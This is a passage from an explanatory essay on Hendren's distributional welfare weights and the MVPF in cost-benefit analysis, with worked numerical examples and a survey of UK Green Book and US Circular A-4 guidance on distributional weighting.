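If the trainees are low earners, the course passes easily, and they could pay for it through a smaller tax credit. Reducing each trainee's credit by $900 would save the government $1,035. After paying the course's net cost of $800, the government would have $235 left, and each trainee would still be $100 better off.

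Hendren applies this test to housing vouchers in Chicago, which fall slightly below the standard, so the recipients would have been better off if the government had spent the same money on a tax cut for them. Adult job training under the Job Training Partnership Act is above the standard, because trainees earned more and relied less on other benefits. The estimates are imprecise, and Hendren presents them as illustrations of the method, not as conclusions about the programmes.

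Economists also disagree about whether to use the MVPF. Bergstrom, Dodds and Rios list several rivals, including the benefit-cost ratio. One version of that ratio counts extra tax revenue as a benefit instead of subtracting it from the cost. The training course would score 1,200/1,000, or 1.2, on this ratio, compared with an MVPF of 1.25. If $900 of the cost came back in taxes, the ratio would be 1.9 and the MVPF would be 10. The MVPF is more convenient for a comparison with a tax cut because it measures the benefit per dollar of net spending.

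### When plain sums are enough

In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued that governments should redistribute through taxes and choose programmes by adding up benefits and costs without weights. Louis Kaplow later developed this argument. Their approach agrees with Hendren's, despite seeming to conflict with it, if a programme affects people's work in the same way as a tax cut of equal value.

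Suppose a park costs $105 per low earner to build and is worth $100 to each of them. If it changes how much they work by as much as a $100 tax credit would, it costs the government another $15, or $120 in total. The tax credit costs $115, so the park fails. It also fails on the plain sum, since it costs $105 to build and is worth only $100. The extra $15 appears on both sides of Hendren's comparison and cancels out.

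If the park has no effect on work, it costs only $105 in total and is better than the tax credit. The weights therefore matter when a programme and an equally valuable tax cut have different effects on work. Hendren thinks this is true of many programmes, such as job training, which may raise people's earning power.

### People at the same income who gain different amounts

In the regulation example, every low earner gained $100. If half had instead gained $200 and the other half nothing, the average gain would be the same, but the government could no longer compensate the high earners without harming anyone. An income tax that takes $100 from each low earner would make those who gained nothing worse off.

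Hendren solves this by running the test twice. With the smallest gain at each income, the weighted sum is 0 − 84.50, or −$84.50. If this sum were positive, everyone could gain from the regulation combined with suitable tax changes. With the largest gain at each income, the sum is 230 − 84.50, or +$145.50. If this sum were negative, tax changes alone could make everyone better off than the regulation would. The analyst can draw neither conclusion here.

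This problem will arise often. Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is worth much more to the sick than to the healthy, for example. An analyst could estimate separate weights for people with different medical spending as well as different incomes. The analyst would then need to know what it costs to help each group through policies that treat the groups differently, and estimates of this are harder to find than estimates of how people respond to income taxes.

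### Large reforms

The weights measure the cost of the first dollar of compensation, and later dollars may cost more. In the earlier top-bracket example with an elasticity of 0.25, raising the top rate from 42.5 to 60 percent lowered the top weight from 0.72 to 0.44. A government raising large sums from top earners would therefore get less per dollar than the original weight suggests.

This affects the growth calculation. Undoing three decades of rising inequality would require much higher taxes at the top, so the true loss is probably larger than Hendren's weights imply. He considers the 15–20 percent figure most reliable for small amounts of future growth. If growth stays as unequal as it has been since 1979, average income will overstate the improvement by that much.

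A large policy may also change the weights, for example by changing the distribution of income. The tax system might then be unable to match the policy beforehand or to compensate the losers afterwards, so the policy would pass Hicks's test and fail Kaldor's.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Governments often adopt a policy without compensating the losers. If the regulation is adopted this way, each high earner loses $130, and the weighted sum no longer shows that everyone can gain. Someone who counts every dollar equally should support the regulation if the losers are compensated and oppose it otherwise. Only people whose values match the recovered weights will be indifferent to whether compensation occurs.

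A policy can also fail the test and still be worth adopting. Suppose a regulation gives low earners $100 and costs high earners $200. Its weighted sum is −$15, so it fails. Taking the same $200 from high earners through taxes would raise $130, enough to give low earners $113. But if the legislature refuses to change taxes, that alternative doesn't exist, and someone who values a dollar to low earners four times as much as a dollar to high earners should support the regulation. Hendren leaves such political limits on transfers to future research, though which policies are worth adopting may depend on them.

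### The weights in official guidance

Some governments have considered utilitarian welfare weights for cost-benefit analysis. An analyst can calculate these weights without looking at the tax system, by choosing a value for r, which measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

The main guidance British officials use to assess spending proposals is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). Its supplement, *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, assumes that r is 1 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The supplement is about valuing future benefits, which may go to richer people, but the same r can be used to compare people today. If r is 1, someone who consumes $20,000 a year gets ten times the weight of someone who consumes $200,000. If r is 1.5, the ratio is about 32. Hendren's largest weight is less than twice his smallest.

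The next table applies three sets of weights to policies that affect one person at each of these levels. Hendren's weights at these levels are assumed to be 1.15 and 0.65.

| Effect on low earner | Effect on high earner | Plain sum | Weights of 1.15 and 0.65 | Weights of 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$100 | −$130 | −30 | +30.50 | +870 |
| +$100 | −$500 | −400 | −210 | +500 |
| −$100 | +$200 | +100 | +15 | −800 |

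The second policy passes only with the utilitarian weights. But if the government took the same $500 from the high earner through taxes, it could give the low earner about $283 instead of $100. A utilitarian should therefore prefer the tax change if it is possible. The third policy passes with Hendren's weights because the high earner could compensate the low earner, but a utilitarian should oppose it if that compensation doesn't happen.

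British officials have been cautious about using such weights. The Department for Transport quotes guidance that calls distributional weighting "challenging" in practice and requires analysts to also show the unweighted results. The Treasury updated the Green Book in February 2026 and withdrew earlier editions. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, a proposal with a lower benefit-cost ratio can still be good value for money because of who benefits. This leaves decision-makers to judge the trade-off.

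The United States briefly went further. *Circular A-4* (2023), the White House budget office's guidance on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations, gave agencies the new option of using weights based on the marginal utility of income (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). The office issued the final version in November 2023, and it began to apply in March 2024 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2023).

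Less than a year later, a new administration reversed the change. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which did not offer this option. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, issued in April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) also replaced the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version. Economists are still debating the issue. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, supports a revision with some caveats.

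Which weights an agency should use depends partly on what else the government can do. An environmental regulator can't change income taxes, so it may see a regulation as its only way to help poor households. A finance ministry can choose between the regulation and a tax cut, so the cost of the tax cut matters to its decision. If it used a ratio of ten for regulations while leaving taxes alone, it would accept losses from regulations that it could avoid by redistributing through taxes.
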